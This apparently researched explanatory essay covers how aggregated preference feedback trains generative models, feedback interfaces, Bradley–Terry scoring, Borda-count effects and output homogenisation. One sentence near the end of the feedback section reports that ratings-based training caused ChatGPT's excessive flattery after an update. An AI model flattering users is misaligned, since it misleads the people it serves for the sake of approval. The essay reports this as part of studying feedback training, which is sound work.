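# User control of generative models through aggregated preference feedback, and the homogenisation of their outputs

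## How generative models learn from people's judgements

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other media on request, after training on a large collection of items of the same kind. OpenAI's ChatGPT writes text, and Midjourney, from the company of the same name, makes pictures. Both companies ask people which outputs they like, combine the answers into a signal, usually called aggregated preference feedback, and use it to train later versions. This practice raises the question of whether the people who give the feedback have any real control over the models. It also raises the worry that models trained to please everyone will produce similar outputs, a loss of variety that researchers call homogenisation.

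Preference feedback comes late in a model's development. Developers first train the model on a huge body of existing material, which for text means mostly web pages, until it predicts well what comes next. This produces a base model, which completes text and does not follow instructions, as Barolo explains in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how a base model and a further-trained model respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then ran on through the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a treaty on plant varieties, much like a badly copied web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

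That further training is called post-training, and only part of it uses people's preferences. Developers also train the model on questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer questions, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check, which improves its skill in fields such as mathematics. According to Lambert, preference training largely affects style. In one of Lambert's examples, a user asks how to sleep better. An early model might give a single sentence of advice, while a current one might give headings, numbered steps and a closing rule of thumb. A model's default style is the one it uses when the request, like this one, doesn't specify a style. Since post-training has several parts, a difference between a base model and the finished product does not necessarily come from people's preferences.

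### One round of preference training

While preparing version 8 of its image model, Midjourney asked users to compare pairs of images. Its call for volunteers, *V8 Rating Party!*, told them to select the more beautiful image by their own taste, or press "skip" if they could not decide. Each selection records which of the two images the user preferred for a given request.

An openly published system is a better guide to what can happen to such records afterwards. *ImageReward*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), documents every stage of one. Annotators hired through a data-annotation company ranked sets of four to nine images, each set made for a single request that a real user had typed. Any ranking can be broken down into pairs, and two months of work yielded 136,892 pairs covering 8,878 requests.

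Xu and colleagues then trained a reward model, a second program that takes in a request and an image and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model so that, in each pair of images, the one people preferred gets the higher number. In their illustration, four pictures of an ocean receive 0.6, 0.3, −1.4 and −2.0. A score of 0.6 means nothing alone, because the training uses only the gaps between scores. On comparisons kept out of training, the reward model scored the image the human preferred higher about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Any two annotators also agreed with each other only about 65 per cent of the time, so much of the reward model's error probably reflects disagreement between people.

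The last step is to tune the generator. Xu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model that starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step. The reward model scored its nearly finished pictures, and the training procedure adjusted the generator's internal settings to raise the score. The researchers mixed in ordinary training on existing images to keep the generator from fitting the score too closely. When people compared the tuned version with the original on real users' requests, the tuned version won about 59 per cent of the time, a fairly modest gain.

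The same cycle works for text, with raters comparing two answers to one question instead of two pictures, and is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Barolo notes that developers also take preferences from Reddit upvotes, or from another AI system instead of human raters, and that one popular method trains the generator directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In all these variants, the people who made the judgements are no longer present when the model changes, and the change affects everyone who uses it.

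### Prompts, profiles and pooled votes

Midjourney's documentation page *Personalization* gives the example request "a cat in a field of poppies". The request specifies the cat and the flowers, but not the time of day, the weather, the palette, the cat's expression or whether the result should look like a photograph or a painting. These details have to be decided somehow, and a user can influence them in three ways, which differ mainly in how broadly they apply.

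The user can write a more detailed prompt, the request given to the model. Adding "at dusk, in charcoal" to a request for a picture of a cat changes that picture but leaves the model's defaults unchanged for later requests, whether from the same user or someone else.

Personalisation changes the defaults for one user. In Midjourney, the user ranks pairs of images, and the system applies the recorded tastes whenever the user adds "--p" to the end of a request. A separate setting, from 0 to 1000, controls how strongly it applies them. The news site The Decoder reported in *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* that the feature required 200 ratings or likes at launch. Midjourney later cut the requirement to 40 ratings and said a profile should be fairly stable by 200.

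Aggregated feedback changes the defaults for everybody, including people who have never rated an image. When a request leaves a detail open and no personal profile applies, Midjourney's model fills it in according to the community's general preferences. The Decoder reported in *Midjourney gets personalized models v7 before summer video by end of year* that David Holz, the company's founder, said this is where the recognisable "Midjourney look" comes from.

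When a user picks the better of two pictures, the company can use the choice to build a personal profile or pool it with other people's choices, and the user cannot tell which from the act of choosing. Ratings of chatbot answers are similarly ambiguous. When a user presses thumbs up or down on an answer from the chatbot Claude, its developer, Anthropic, stores the entire conversation for up to five years and unlinks it from the user's account before using the feedback. The rating can therefore help to change a shared model, but it cannot adjust the defaults of the user who gave it.

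### Three levels of homogenisation

The complaint that AI outputs are growing alike can refer to three kinds of homogenisation. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They found homogenisation both within models, where one model's 50 answers hardly differ, and across models, where different models give similar answers. "Time is a river" was the most common metaphor from nearly every model. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) uses homogenisation to mean reduced diversity across users' outputs, such as essays that share their claims, examples or phrasing. This can happen even while AI help improves each essay.

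Homogenisation is a concern when a request has many acceptable answers. Dhingra (2026) points out in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that a question such as "What is the capital of France?" has one right answer, so variety in the responses is error.

A finding about variety at one level, such as within a single model, does not establish the same at another, such as across models. If ten models each had only one metaphor for time, and each had a different one, every model would be completely repetitive, yet a reader who consulted all ten would get ten metaphors. Ten models that each drew evenly on the same thirty metaphors would look varied individually, but over many requests a second model would offer nothing that the first did not.

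People choose, edit and discard what a model produces, so their finished work can be more varied than its outputs. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 people write pitches for a digital camera, and gave a random half of each group an AI assistant. Most of those with the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft. The drafts were strikingly alike, and stories often opened with "I woke up". The texts that people handed in were much more varied, though on most measures still more alike than the work of people writing without the assistant. Studying only the drafts would therefore have overestimated the effect on the writers. Studying only a model's outputs can also underestimate the effect, since people using a varied model can still converge if they all ask it for the same thing.

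What is compared matters as much as the level. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied entries to programming contests on the website Kaggle and found that the wording of the code had become more similar, but found no sign that the contestants' approaches had. Measuring similarity also requires a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, and that answers to one prompt score as similar partly because they share a topic. They do not dispute that the answers are concentrated. In their own sample from 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the metaphors.

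Even a secure result at any of these levels would not establish its cause. Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear why models resemble one another. The possible causes they mention, shared data sources and training on text written by other models, do not involve user ratings.

### When feedback amounts to control

Users can give feedback without controlling how it affects the model. Feedback counts here as meaningful control if it passes four tests: it changes the model, users can foresee how, they can choose among real alternatives, and they can correct the result.

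The test of effect is whether users' ratings change the model, and at least some do. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than its predecessor. OpenAI combined those reports with other labelled comparisons, so it is hard to tell how much the users' reports contributed to the improvement.

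People who rate images can influence a model without being able to foresee the effect. Someone who prefers one cat picture for the animal's face may also be voting unintentionally for warm light and a blurred background, because the click records only which picture won. Midjourney told its version 8 raters that the images were deliberately plain or even bad and did not represent the coming model. In *V8 Rating Party*, its notice for a later round, the company explained that the previous votes had mostly been about learning what is "bad" and the new ones were about what is "good". This gives raters some guidance, but not enough to predict how the finished model will look.

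In a rating round, the company selects the pairs of images that raters compare. A rater who dislikes both images can skip them but cannot suggest another. The company can therefore keep collecting ratings and acting on them without learning that raters wanted something it never showed them.

People are more willing to accept an untested choice when they can reverse it. A Midjourney user who dislikes what personalisation does to a picture can leave off the marker and run the request again. Users cannot remove the community's default in this way. They can work around it in a prompt or apply a personal profile over it, but it stays in place for everyone else.

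Feedback can pass one of these tests and fail another, and it can partly pass most of them. Personalisation does fairly well on effect and correction for the user's own pictures, but it gives that user no say over the shared model.

### Two expectations

Many people expect mass feedback to give the public a voice. A limited set of hired raters supplied the judgements before chatbots opened to everyone, but now anyone with a browser can add one. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe this as a "bottom-up" way of deciding which values a system should follow, and note that participatory methods in general promise AI that is more "democratic" and more pluralistic. Midjourney similarly invited its raters to help the system learn "what new things community wants". On this view, a model trained on millions of choices reflects its users' preferences more closely than one shaped by a few designers' taste.

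Pooling raters' preferences could instead produce an average that nobody chose. If half the raters love stark ink drawings and the other half love saturated oils, a system that must score well with both may settle on something mild that neither half would have picked. Dhingra cites research in which averaging over diverse preferences produced models that fail to tell users apart. Xu and colleagues concede that the single reward model in their own system cannot represent the variety of human aesthetics, and they suggest training several.

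Both expectations depend on the step that combines many people's judgements into one signal. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists, as one of the method's presumptions, that adding up and comparing individual preferences can successfully represent many users in a single model.

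## Who gives feedback and what they can say with it

A company can only combine the feedback its users are able to give, and most feedback tools let them say very little. A user can mark an answer as good or bad, or pick one of two pictures. The tools usually don't record the reason for the choice, though it would help anyone trying to steer a model.

### What each kind of feedback records

ChatGPT launched in 2022 with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for its answers. A click records approval or disapproval of one answer but not the reason, so a user who caught a false date and a user who found the tone too cheerful send OpenAI the same thumbs-down.

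A choice between two answers suits training better, since reward models learn from pairs. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that by May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes showed users two answers and asked which they preferred. The choice carries at most one bit of information, because it records which answer won but not whether the decision was close or whether the user thought both answers were useless.

Users can also ask for a new answer to the same question. When they did this in 2023, ChatGPT asked whether the new answer was better, worse or the same. This gave OpenAI another comparison, though probably a lopsided one, because people often regenerate an answer that has disappointed them, and the rating doesn't show why it did.

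Free text is the only one of these channels that lets users give reasons in their own words. In 2023, ChatGPT's text box opened only after a user clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. It came with checkboxes based on "helpful, honest, and harmless", a common formula among AI developers for how models should behave. Comments are harder to use than clicks because a company has to interpret them before turning them into a score.

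Cooper and Zafiroglu describe how OpenAI gradually narrowed the feedback it asked for. When ChatGPT launched, the company ran a competition that invited free-form reports of possible harms, with $500 in credits for the winners. By May 2024, ChatGPT was responding to a thumbs-down with a list of categories instead of the empty text box it had once offered. A list captures part of a user's reason only if the company anticipated that reason.

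Companies can also infer preferences from behaviour, such as saving a picture or copying an answer. In April 2023 the AI researcher Jim Fan guessed, in a remark quoted by Willison (2023), that Midjourney was treating every request to enlarge (upscale) an image as a vote for that image over the alternatives. The idea is plausible because such signals are easy to collect. But companies can easily misread them, since someone may enlarge a picture to inspect a mangled hand, or copy an answer to show a friend how bad it is. Users may also not know that these actions count as feedback.

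Large numbers of clicks can partly make up for the lack of stated reasons. If people choose the warmer-lit picture in most of several thousand pairs, whatever else the pictures show, a reward model can learn that people tend to prefer warm light. When features usually appear together, however, the model still cannot reliably separate their effects on people's choices.

Nijijourney's *Introducing Personalization!* (2024) describes a similar mixing of style and subject in its anime image generator, which the company Spellbrush makes with Midjourney. Several users' rating profiles produced extremely handsome men, and all of these profiles turned out to belong to women. The developers' explanation is that people look more closely at subjects they care about, so their ratings contain more information about how to draw those subjects. This is only an anecdote, given without figures, but it shows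 how a vote that a company reads as a judgement of style can depend on what the picture is of.

### Who was rating ChatGPT in 2023

In May 2023, when roughly 15 per cent of American adults had tried ChatGPT, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 of its users around the world. They recruited through their own social media accounts, forums popular with programmers and ChatGPT enthusiasts, and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. On Prolific, they screened people by first asking whether they used chatbots and had submitted feedback. The results therefore describe how people give feedback, but cannot be used to estimate what share of all users do.

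| Channel | Respondents who had used it | Of those, how many did so at least about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 76.0% | 53.3% |
| Rating a regenerated answer | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| Free text | 29.0% | 26.4% |

The feedback channel that lets users give a reason was thus both the least common and the least frequently used. Effort probably explains much of this, since clicking is easier than writing a sentence, although almost everyone who had given feedback found it easy.

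More than three-quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63 per cent were men. Over half lived in Europe outside the United Kingdom, while only 23 people came from North America and nine from Asia. About 41 per cent had used AI or data-science tools more than casually before they tried ChatGPT, and about a fifth worked or had worked in the field. Recruiting on programmers' forums must account for some of this. Within the sample, daily users were more likely to click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people with earlier AI experience were more likely to write comments, but both associations were weak.

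The 152 people who had written comments mainly wanted to help AI development. Raising social or ethical concerns ranked last among the motives the survey listed, although OpenAI had asked users at launch to report harms. Cooper and Zafiroglu think the interface's design steered people towards commenting on performance. The sample could also explain this ranking, since people with a background in AI may care most about performance however a company words its form.

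Only 17 of these 152 people (11.2 per cent) had received any follow-up from OpenAI, and 15 of those 17 were satisfied with it. Asked whether the company had dealt with the issue that made them write, nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed. Many of them presumably had no way of knowing. Users who never learn what happened to their feedback will find it hard to predict what further feedback will do.

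Cooper and Zafiroglu also conclude that the interface discourages collective input. Each user rates alone and cannot discuss an answer with others in the feedback tool or revise a rating after a change of mind. If a hundred teachers notice the same mistake in ChatGPT's history answers, they can each submit a rating but cannot make a joint complaint. This conclusion rests on an analysis of the design, and the survey did not test whether people would give different feedback if they could talk to one another first.

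Such conversations do happen elsewhere. About a fifth of the respondents had shared their opinions of ChatGPT through other channels, most often on X, and users argue about it on Reddit and on OpenAI's own forum. It is unclear whether any of this reaches the people who train the models. OpenAI has funded research on "democratic inputs" to AI, and Anthropic has experimented with public deliberation over the principles that guide Claude. Cooper and Zafiroglu considered these efforts peripheral compared with the buttons, and pointed out that the companies still ask people only about a model's outputs, not about what to build.

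The survey paper warns against generalising from its results. Its sample does not statistically represent ChatGPT's users, or even those who give feedback, because OpenAI does not publish how many there are or who they are. Respondents reported what they remembered doing. They were also early adopters, and the much larger group of people who have started using chatbots since may behave differently.

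### Feedback tools in 2025

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative features, most of them popular, as of March 2025. Eight had no dedicated way to give feedback on those features. The other 32 included ChatGPT, Claude, Google Search's AI summaries and six eBay features. The researchers compared the 32 feedback tools on 16 points of design, such as where the buttons were and whether users could take back a rating. Then 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and legal experts, assessed 12 of the tools against 11 usability criteria. Finally, the researchers watched 13 eBay users try a prototype of an improved tool.

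eBay funded the work through a grant, employs two of the four authors and reviewed the manuscript. The researchers from outside the company ran the user tests. Even so, the criteria and the staff's opinions may reflect what a shopping site wants from feedback.

Some of the faults they found keep people from giving feedback at all. Several products hid the feedback buttons in a menu, or showed them only when the user hovered over the answer or held a finger on it. Products almost always asked for negative feedback, but they asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Such a product collects much more information about what to avoid than about what to keep.

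Other faults make clicks harder to interpret. Even when the screen showed a single generated item, the eBay users disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to that item or to the whole feature. Lists of preset reasons contained phrases such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", which make sense to a developer but not to most users. Some lists allowed only one reason, and some had no option for bias or harm. Several of the eBay users asked to imagine a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it, because they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. If other users do the same, thumbs data will understate the most serious failures.

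Frik and colleagues inspected each product only once, so they did not measure whether any of this had improved, and companies may have redesigned their tools since March 2025. A cautious comparison with the 2023 survey suggests that little had changed for users. In 2023, ChatGPT users could not revise a rating, and users of many of the products in the later study still could not edit or withdraw one. Preset reasons had become common by then, so companies were collecting more explanation than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides, though users mainly chose from lists the companies had written.

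Better explanations seem worth collecting. Frik and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave a chatbot good-or-bad ratings, written comments and multiple-choice reasons for its failures. Feedback on particular parts of the system improved it more than feedback on the whole answer did, and combining several kinds of feedback worked best. They also cite work showing that detailed feedback is hard to elicit and use, which helps explain why thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons have lasted.

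### Midjourney's ranking rounds

Midjourney relies on its users' rankings more openly than most companies do. The instructions in its *V7 Rating Party!* are almost the same as those for version 8, and both have raters press 1 to choose the left image, 2 to choose the right and 3 to skip. The images come from random prompts that community members have written, so subjects that few users request will rarely come up.

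Midjourney runs extra rounds when it notices a gap in its ratings. In *High-res rating*, it said it had never held a ranking round at the full 2K resolution and asked users to compare images at that size to help tune versions 8.1 and 8.2. Before releasing a video model, it asked people to rate real videos from around the internet so that the model could learn which combinations of motion and composition people like. During early testing of version 8, users could also mark their own pictures with "I like this image" or "I don't like this image", according to *V8 Alpha*.

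Midjourney's help page *Complete Tasks* now sorts the rating tasks by purpose. Picking favourites from a grid builds the user's personal profile, a separate vote selects pictures for the public Explore page, and choosing between pairs helps calibrate a new version. Midjourney acknowledged in *Personalization and Web Updates* that it replaced pairs with a scrolling list for profiles partly because comparing images one against one made people anxious. It does not ask raters to explain their choices in any of these image tasks.

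Midjourney also gives the 2,000 people who rate the most each day an extra hour of fast computing time, which they need an active subscription to use. This favours speed and volume. The company evidently saw the risk, because it warned in *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours* that it might ban people who used bots or mashed buttons at random. Even if every rater is honest, someone who rates a thousand pairs has more influence than someone who rates ten, unless the company corrects for it.

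In *Personalization (--p)*, the announcement of its personal profiles, Midjourney attributed its default style to "the combined biases and preferences of our community", as Holz has. In *Version 8.2*, the company promised images that were "more creative, bold, sophisticated, edgy and fresh" and thanked users whose ratings had made the update possible. These are the company's own descriptions of its product, and they include no comparison between a model trained on the rankings and one trained without them, so they cannot show how much of the style the raters produced.

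The staff's decisions seem to matter too. When Midjourney opened version 8 for testing, after its rating rounds, the company said it was still working on the "default" aesthetics. When it made version 8.1 the standard model, it described the model's aesthetics as consistent with version 7's. Raters' tastes may have stayed the same, or the company may have chosen to keep a look its customers knew.

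Nijijourney has been more open about the role of its makers' taste, and in 2024 described its default style as the one its own researchers wanted. Users cannot tell from a picture made by either program whether its style came from a vote or from an employee's taste.

### Users, annotators and their weight

Developers collect preference data from hired annotators as well as ordinary users. Annotators typically compare outputs before a model's release and follow written criteria, and they have to judge every pair they are given. Users mostly give feedback after release, on their own requests and by their own standards, and only when an answer is good or bad enough to prompt a reaction. Some datasets contain no feedback from a product's users. For example, Xu and colleagues trained their image reward model on comparisons from hired annotators.

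Midjourney's ranking rounds fall somewhere in between. The raters are customers who volunteer, but the company selects the images they judge and rewards the most active raters.

OpenAI's disclosures, including those about the mixed data behind GPT-4's reward models, show that both groups can matter but not how much each does. Frik and colleagues recount that in 2025 the company named a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one cause of ChatGPT's excessive flattery after an update. That account does not make clear what share of the signal came from users. Midjourney's calls for raters for versions 7 and 8 also don't specify how much weight the rankings carry relative to other data or the staff's own judgement.

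Users usually learn even less when they click. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined did not show on screen whether feedback would retrain the model for everyone or only adjust one person's recommendations, or who would see it. When a product did explain this, the explanation usually appeared only after the user had clicked a thumb icon, and sometimes after the product had sent the vote.

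## How many judgements become one score

A reward model outputs one number for each picture or answer, but its training data contain only choices between two outputs. Developers usually turn these choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same idea in 1929 to rank players in tournaments.

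### From choices to scores

Suppose that each output has a strength, some positive number s, and that A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, people choose A three times out of four. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength, r, as the score, so s_A = exp(r_A). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives the usual form:

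P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored output a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses one score per output for the whole population and has no term for the person choosing. One justification assumes that every output has a true quality, which people misjudge by random amounts. If those errors follow a certain bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. On that assumption, someone who picks the less popular output has made a mistake. But the same vote could come from someone with different taste, and the formula cannot distinguish a difference in taste from a mistake.

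To fit the scores, a developer starts with arbitrary ones and adjusts them until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual winner. A winner given a 90 per cent chance adds 0.11, and one given a 10 per cent chance adds 2.30, so surprising results change the scores most. If an output wins more often than its score predicts, raising the score reduces the total penalty. The adjustments stop when every output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

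### Four styles and three groups

Suppose a company asks people to compare four picture styles, and its raters form three equal groups with these rankings, best first:

- A, D, B, C
- B, D, C, A
- C, D, A, B

D is everyone's second choice. This example assumes that the company shows every pair equally often and that people always choose the style they rank higher. D then wins two thirds of the votes against A, because only the people whose favourite is A vote against D. The same is true for B and C.

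| Style | Share of votes against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 0 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 1/3 | 4/9 | 0 |
| D | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | – | 2/3 | 0.69 |

A, B and C have equally good records, so they get equal scores. Only differences matter, so we can set all three to 0. D's score, d, must then give D a two-thirds chance against each of them:

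1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = 2/3, so exp(−d) = 1/2, and d = ln 2, about 0.69

With these scores, the formula gives A a chance of 1/2 against B, 1/2 against C and 1/3 against D. The average of these is 4/9, which matches A's actual average. The other styles' records fit as well.

The formula gets the averages right but half of the individual predictions wrong. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes, but the formula predicts three ties. More data would not help, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent.

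The scores also don't show that a third of the raters love each of A, B and C. Those three styles would score equally even if everyone were indifferent between them. A generator trained hard enough on these four scores would produce almost nothing but D.

### The Borda count

D's victory is an instance of a general result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people with different preferences supply the comparisons, ordinary preference learning ranks the options by a voting rule called Borda count. With four candidates, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. Three voters, one from each group, would give D a total of six points and every other style four.

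The result holds because counting points this way is equivalent to averaging an option's share of the vote against all its rivals. At the best fit, each option's average predicted chance of winning equals its average actual share. Since an option's predicted chance rises with its score, an option with a higher average share must have a higher score.

The Borda count can fail to select the option that a majority ranks first. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins seven of the comparisons, blue six and green two, so red gets the highest score.

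Red is ahead only because green is on the list. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. A company's choice of images to show its raters can therefore change which one scores highest, even if no rater changes their mind. Near-copies have a similar effect. With two almost identical greens on the list, red would win twelve comparisons and blue nine. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for language models, which often produce many wordings of the same answer.

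Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, blue would win six comparisons, green five and red four. Ordinary raters rarely know enough about other people's votes to try this, but an organised group might.

The Borda result assumes that each output can have any score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the output, so a change that corrects one score also moves others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, as a result, a reward model can score one answer higher even when every rater prefers the other. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

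Developers could choose a different rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every way of training on preferences amounts to a collective decision rule, so none is neutral. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training objectives that follow other voting rules, including Copeland's, which ranks options by how many rivals each beats in a majority vote. Copeland's rule would choose blue in the colour example.

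Majority rule would still choose D among the four styles, because a majority prefers it to each rival. A style that is nobody's favourite can therefore win under majority rule as well as under Borda's. Counting only first choices would eliminate D but leave A, B and C tied. If everyone must receive the same style, at least two thirds of the raters will not get their favourite, whichever rule the company picks.

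### Strength of feeling

These votes don't record how much anyone cares. Suppose we could measure each person's satisfaction with a style from 0 to 1. In one possible population, people give their favourite style 1.0, D 0.3, their third choice 0.2 and their last 0.1. D is then the worst style to give everyone, with an average satisfaction of 0.3, compared with 0.43 for A, B or C. In another population, people feel the same about everything except D, which they give 0.9, making it the best style to give everyone by a wide margin. Both populations vote identically, so they produce identical scores.

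Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college and asks its users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of its users are well off and would rather read something else. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves its answers for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

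Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the option with the highest average satisfaction. They also found that the scores rank options correctly by that measure under certain conditions, roughly when people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every option. The grant does not meet this condition, because a few students care about it enormously and most hardly at all.

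Giving more weight to strong feelings isn't always better. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count gives these people less influence, which may be an advantage when their demands are harmful.

### How much satisfaction a single score can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large the loss from missing information can be. They define distortion as the highest average satisfaction any shared policy could achieve, divided by the average the training method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In the population that gives D only 0.3, choosing D instead of A produces a ratio of about 1.44.

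Their bounds assume a single request with a fixed list of possible answers, and that each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1. They also assume that people choose between two answers according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, so they usually pick the one they like better but sometimes don't. The number of comparisons is unlimited, though each person may supply only one.

A quantity called β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If someone comparing their most and least liked answers picks the least liked one 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6. Unreliable choices are helpful because people with weak preferences choose less consistently than people with strong ones, so the vote shares contain some information about how strongly people feel. As β grows, that information disappears and the possible loss increases.

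With one comparison per person and a long enough list of answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 4.6 this is about 2.34, so in some populations people get only about 43 per cent of the average satisfaction they could have had. The proof uses a small minority who love one answer and no other, and a majority who mildly like every answer except that one. Gölz and colleagues choose the sizes of the two groups so that every comparison ends in a tie. The votes then don't show which answer the minority loves, so no method can do better than chance at finding it.

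One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this best possible guarantee. It trains the generator to produce answers that win at least half the time against those of any rival policy, rather than answers that maximise a single score. Ordinary reward-model training has a weaker guarantee. If the generator can move freely to the highest-scoring answer, the worst-case distortion at β = 4.6 is greater than 2.34 but at most 2.34², or about 5.5.

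In practice, developers usually keep the generator close to an earlier version of itself, which makes the worst case much worse. The generator may then be unable to produce the highest-scoring answer and have to choose among lower-ranked ones. If raters seldom compared the lower-ranked answers with each other, those answers' scores depend mostly on comparisons with the highest-scoring one and can put them in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues constructed cases in which the distortion grows exponentially with β. They found no upper limit on the distortion when the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

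These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training does better when the compared answers come from the model being tuned. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) found much smaller losses in an experiment with real ratings, reported in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured satisfaction directly from ratings they had held back. Nash learning produced an average distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the possible answers to an open-ended request, so these figures may not carry over to chatbots.

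Distortion also doesn't measure how much satisfaction is lost by using one policy for everyone, because it compares a system only with the best shared policy. Brodkey and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common kinds of user who want different answers. Each is fully satisfied by the answer they want and not at all by the other. Any shared answer, or any random mix of the two, gives an average satisfaction of one half, while giving each user the answer they want gives an average of 1. A system could therefore have a perfect distortion of 1 and still provide only half the possible satisfaction.

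### When developers treat disagreement as noise

Before fitting scores, many developers keep only the majority's choice in each pair and discard the dissenting votes as errors. In the four-style example, this turns D's two-thirds victories into unanimous ones. D's best-fitting score, previously 0.69, then has no finite value and would keep rising unless the training procedure limited it. Discarding the dissenting votes can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting scores to majority labels produces Copeland's ranking instead of Borda's, so blue would replace red in the colour example.

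Most disagreement between annotators seems to come from differences in taste or interpretation rather than error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections of chatbot answers in which several annotators had judged each pair. After setting aside cases where people had only slight preferences, they found opposing choices in 39 per cent of the pairs in one collection and 24 per cent in the other. They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes. The most common was length, as when annotators disagreed about whether a question about gold and silver necklaces deserved 356 words or 53. Other common causes were formatting and requests with two reasonable interpretations. Factual errors and similar faults played a part in 14 per cent of the disputed pairs in one collection and 24 per cent in the other.

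Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on these data and tested them on new pairs. When people had disagreed about a pair, the models still scored one answer above the other by about as much as when people had agreed. A Bradley–Terry model should give closer scores when the vote is divided, but training on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice did not solve the problem. Training a generator on such scores pushes it about as strongly towards a long answer that half the raters dislike as towards one that nearly everyone prefers.

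Some developers remove contested pairs. The published version of the HelpSteer2 collection leaves out examples with high disagreement, and the developers of HPSv3, an image reward model, also filtered contested pairs from their data. This makes the data cleaner but removes evidence that people's tastes differ.

Raters can also disagree because they apply different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs, and one trained only on the harmlessness judgements did so in 3.7 per cent. A model trained on both, without being told which criterion applied to which judgement,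 did so in 25.1 per cent. Few people would deliberately choose that compromise, since it makes the chatbot easier to misuse than training on the harmlessness judgements alone would.

### Where a single score works

People agree much more about some qualities than about others, and a single score is easiest to defend where they agree. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) measured how closely six trained annotators agreed about pictures from three image generators, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.81 when annotators rated the accuracy of writing inside a picture from 1 to 5, and 0.96 when they marked each word as right or wrong. Hardly anyone wants misspelt words in a picture, so averaging people's votes on the accuracy of writing does little harm.

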